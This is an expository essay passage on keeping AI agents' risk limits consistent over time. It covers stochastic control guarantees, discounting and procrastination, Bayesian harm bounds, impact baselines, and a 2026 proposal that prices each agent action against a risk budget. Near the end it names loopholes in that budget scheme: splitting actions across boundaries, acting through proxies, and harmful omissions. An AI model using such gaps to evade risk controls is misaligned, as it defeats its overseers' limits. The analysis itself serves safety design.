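Control engineers have developed methods that guarantee a limit on the probability of a violation as calculated from the starting state, and others that can recalculate it from a later state. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) bases the guarantee on the starting state. New measurements affect only the costs that the controller minimizes, so a large disturbance, such as a storm, can't leave the controller without an allowed plan. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) describes a controller that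 can restart from a later measured state. The guarantee then covers the probability of a violation calculated from that state, so it differs from the guarantee made at the start.

Restarting can also change which plan is best. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) studies a limit on the probability of a bad outcome at a fixed final date. Suppose the limit is 5% and there is an even chance of a storm next year. The agent chooses a plan with a 10% risk if the storm comes and none if it doesn't, which averages 5%. Suppose the designer then applies the 5% limit again once the weather is known. If the storm came, the agent has to abandon a plan that was allowed a year earlier. If it didn't, the agent may take a 5% risk that its original plan didn't include.

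Carpentier and colleagues trace the problem to the information the agent uses to make decisions. A limit on probability covers all the futures that were possible at the start, but the agent can measure only the one that happened. They show that plans stay consistent if decisions depend on the probability distribution of the state as well as the state itself. In the example, the agent would have to remember that it had assigned the whole risk to the storm. They add that the general calculation is intractable in practice because a probability distribution can have infinitely many dimensions. Yan and colleagues' controller instead carries forward a single number, the adjusted limit on discounted violations.

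### Putting things off forever

Restarting the clock can also keep an agent from ever finishing its task. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that counts only rewards in the current step and the next one. At each step it can collect a reward or wait, and the reward grows a little each time it waits. The agent always prefers to wait one step and then collect, so it never collects anything. An agent that counts all rewards up to a fixed date doesn't change its plans this way, but someone has to choose the date beforehand.

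They prove that an agent's plans stay consistent in every environment exactly when its later discount weights are the original weights multiplied by a constant. If the weights depend only on the distance from the present, only geometric discounting qualifies. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested hyperbolic discounting in simulation. The agent kept to its plans at all but one of the settings tried. At the remaining setting, it kept taking a small immediate reward, and at every step it planned to leave for a larger reward on the next step.

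The theorem is about discount weights, which can all be multiplied by ten without changing which plan is best. But multiplying the permitted doubt by ten, for example from 1% to 10%, changes which plans the rule allows. If the agent has learned nothing new, restarting the clock leaves every requirement unchanged only when c(t) is constant.

Even a constant requirement lets risk accumulate from one plan to the next. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a bound that avoids this accumulation. It considers a set of theories about the world, one of which is true, and updates their probabilities as data arrive. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory never falls below δ times its initial probability, however long the process runs. From this follows a limit on the probability of harm that holds at every step at once:

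$$P(\text{harm}_t \mid \text{true theory}) \le \max_i \frac{P(i \mid \text{data})\; P(\text{harm}_t \mid i)}{\delta\, P(\text{true theory})},$$

where P(true theory) is the probability assigned before any data.

The certainty doesn't have to fall, because each limit uses all the data collected so far rather than relying on a century-long forecast made on the agent's first day. But the resulting estimate is very cautious. If δ is 1% and the true theory started with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is 100,000 times the largest product in the numerator, so it is useful only if that product is below one in 100,000. The designer also doesn't know which theory is true, so has to assume a minimum for its initial probability.

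### Restarting the baseline

The designer can restart the baseline separately from the clock. If the baseline restarts at each decision, harm the agent has already set in motion becomes part of the comparison, so Lindner and colleagues want such comparisons to include simulated future effects.

If the clock restarts but the baseline stays fixed at the start, later checks still count the damage. If the agent has weakened the dam and repair is possible, it has to repair the dam before any plan can pass. If repair is impossible, no plan passes, and the designer needs a fallback for the agent, such as handing the pumps to the engineers.

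Keeping the baseline fixed for decades also has dangers. If the agent's schedule dries out a floodplain and people build houses there, restoring the original river twenty years later would flood them. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change could do severe harm if people have made decisions based on it. They suggest a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole policy for a limited period and compares it with doing nothing during that period. This gives a robot a reason to close the door after fetching groceries, but it doesn't account for harm that occurs after the period ends.

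### Pricing each side effect

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a May 2026 working paper by the insurance researcher Hao-Hsuan Chen, keeps the risk assessment consistent over time by pricing each side effect. Before an agent acts, the system calculates a toll for the action and allows it only if the remaining budget covers the toll.

The toll depends on a safe default, which is the least committing action that serves the same intention. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is recording the proposed deletion. The contract fixes these defaults in advance so that the operator can't pick a convenient comparison after seeing the toll. If L is the total loss by the final date T, the toll for action a at time t is

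$$\text{toll}_t(a) = \rho_t(L \mid a) - \rho_t(L \mid \text{safe default}).$$

Here ρ measures risk in units of money, and both terms assume the same later behaviour by the agent. A negative toll counts as zero, so the agent can't earn extra budget by reducing risk.

At the final date, ρ is the loss. At each earlier date, the system calculates ρ from its possible values one step later. Chen proves that this makes the assessments consistent, meaning that if one prospect will look at least as risky as another in every circumstance at a later date, it also looks at least as risky now. Some common risk measures, including the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, lack this property if the system simply recalculates them at each step.

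The paper's reference measure is

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\theta L}\right],$$

where a larger θ means more caution. Take an action with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a safe default that loses nothing. The expected loss is $1,000. If losses are in units of $100,000 and θ is 3, the toll is about $5,800. A budget of $20,000 covers three such actions and leaves about $2,500. The system then has to block the fourth, replace it with the safe default or ask a person.

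The system uses cautious estimates of the tolls because exact calculations would take too long. Chen's main guarantee is that if every estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − δ, then the true tolls of all executed actions add up to no more than the starting budget with at least that probability. Unlike c(t), this certainty doesn't fall with time.

The guarantee limits tolls, but actual losses can still exceed the budget. In the example, the three permitted actions have about a 3% chance of causing at least one loss of $100,000, which is five times the budget. Chen doesn't claim that tolls make an agent safer overall. The agent's reward may favour dangerous behaviour that the tolls merely shift elsewhere, or an action may have no safer substitute, so the agent just refuses. The estimates are also hard to validate when the agent's choices depend on them, because the usual statistical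 methods assume that future cases resemble past ones.

The toll also excludes anything that happens after the final date, T. If T is ten years away, a dam failure in year 11 doesn't count. Renewing the contract with a new budget would cover later years, but it would also let the agent take the same amount of risk again.

The paper does address damage that an agent causes in small steps. Within one "underwriting boundary", such as one company's payments over a set period, the toll can depend on the agent's cumulative exposure, so splitting a large action into small ones doesn't change the total toll. If the dam's hazard counted as exposure, an agent that raised it by 1% a day would pay for the whole increase. This protection doesn't automatically extend to an agent that works through a proxy or spreads its actions over several boundaries.

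The framework also doesn't account for omissions. If the toll for opening a valve is set on the assumption that the waterworks agent will close it an hour later, the toll is small, and the framework adds nothing to it if the agent leaves the valve open.

Chen leaves practical tests to a companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), which applies the same kind of budget to software agents. It presents a reproducible test procedure but doesn't claim to offer the standard benchmark for the risks of autonomous agents.
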